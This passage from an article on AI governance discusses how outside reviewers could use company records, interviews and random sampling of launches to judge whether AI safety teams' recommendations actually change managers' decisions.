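| The decision that followed, with the date and the name of whoever made it | Whether managers accepted the advice and who had the final say | Acceptance doesn't prove that the advice caused the decision |
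| Written reasons for overruling the team | Whether managers disputed the danger or put the schedule first | Managers may write reasons with a future reader in mind |
| Earlier versions of launch and training plans, with comments | Changes that product staff made before any formal review | A comment may repeat something they had already decided |

Suppose a reviewer finds that a company's safety team made 20 formal recommendations and managers accepted 15. If launch plans written before the team gave its advice already included nine of those 15 measures, the advice changed at most six decisions, and the 75 per cent acceptance rate overstates its effect. The plans might also show that product staff added eight other safeguards after a safety researcher commented on an early draft. A list of formal recommendations would omit these eight safeguards, even though they outnumber the changes made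 through the formal process.

The reviewer would then have to ask the people who wrote the plans why they included the nine measures. The safety team deserves some of the credit if they expected it to insist on the measures, but not if a customer's contract required them. Access to documents therefore works best together with private interviews, which METR asked AI developers to allow when it proposed standards for such reviews in October.

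Reviewers should also choose themselves which launches to study, since a company will probably offer ones it is proud of. A random sample of all planned models would let them compare the file on the cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra release with files on launches that nobody outside the company has heard of.

Records from before the September 2026 pledges may be the most trustworthy. Managers now know that outsiders could read their files, so they may accept more safety advice, or they may move their disagreements to phone calls. If a reviewer sees only the newer files and finds that safety staff win nearly every recorded argument, the reviewer would have to work out whether the staff had gained influence or managers had stopped putting their disagreements in writing.
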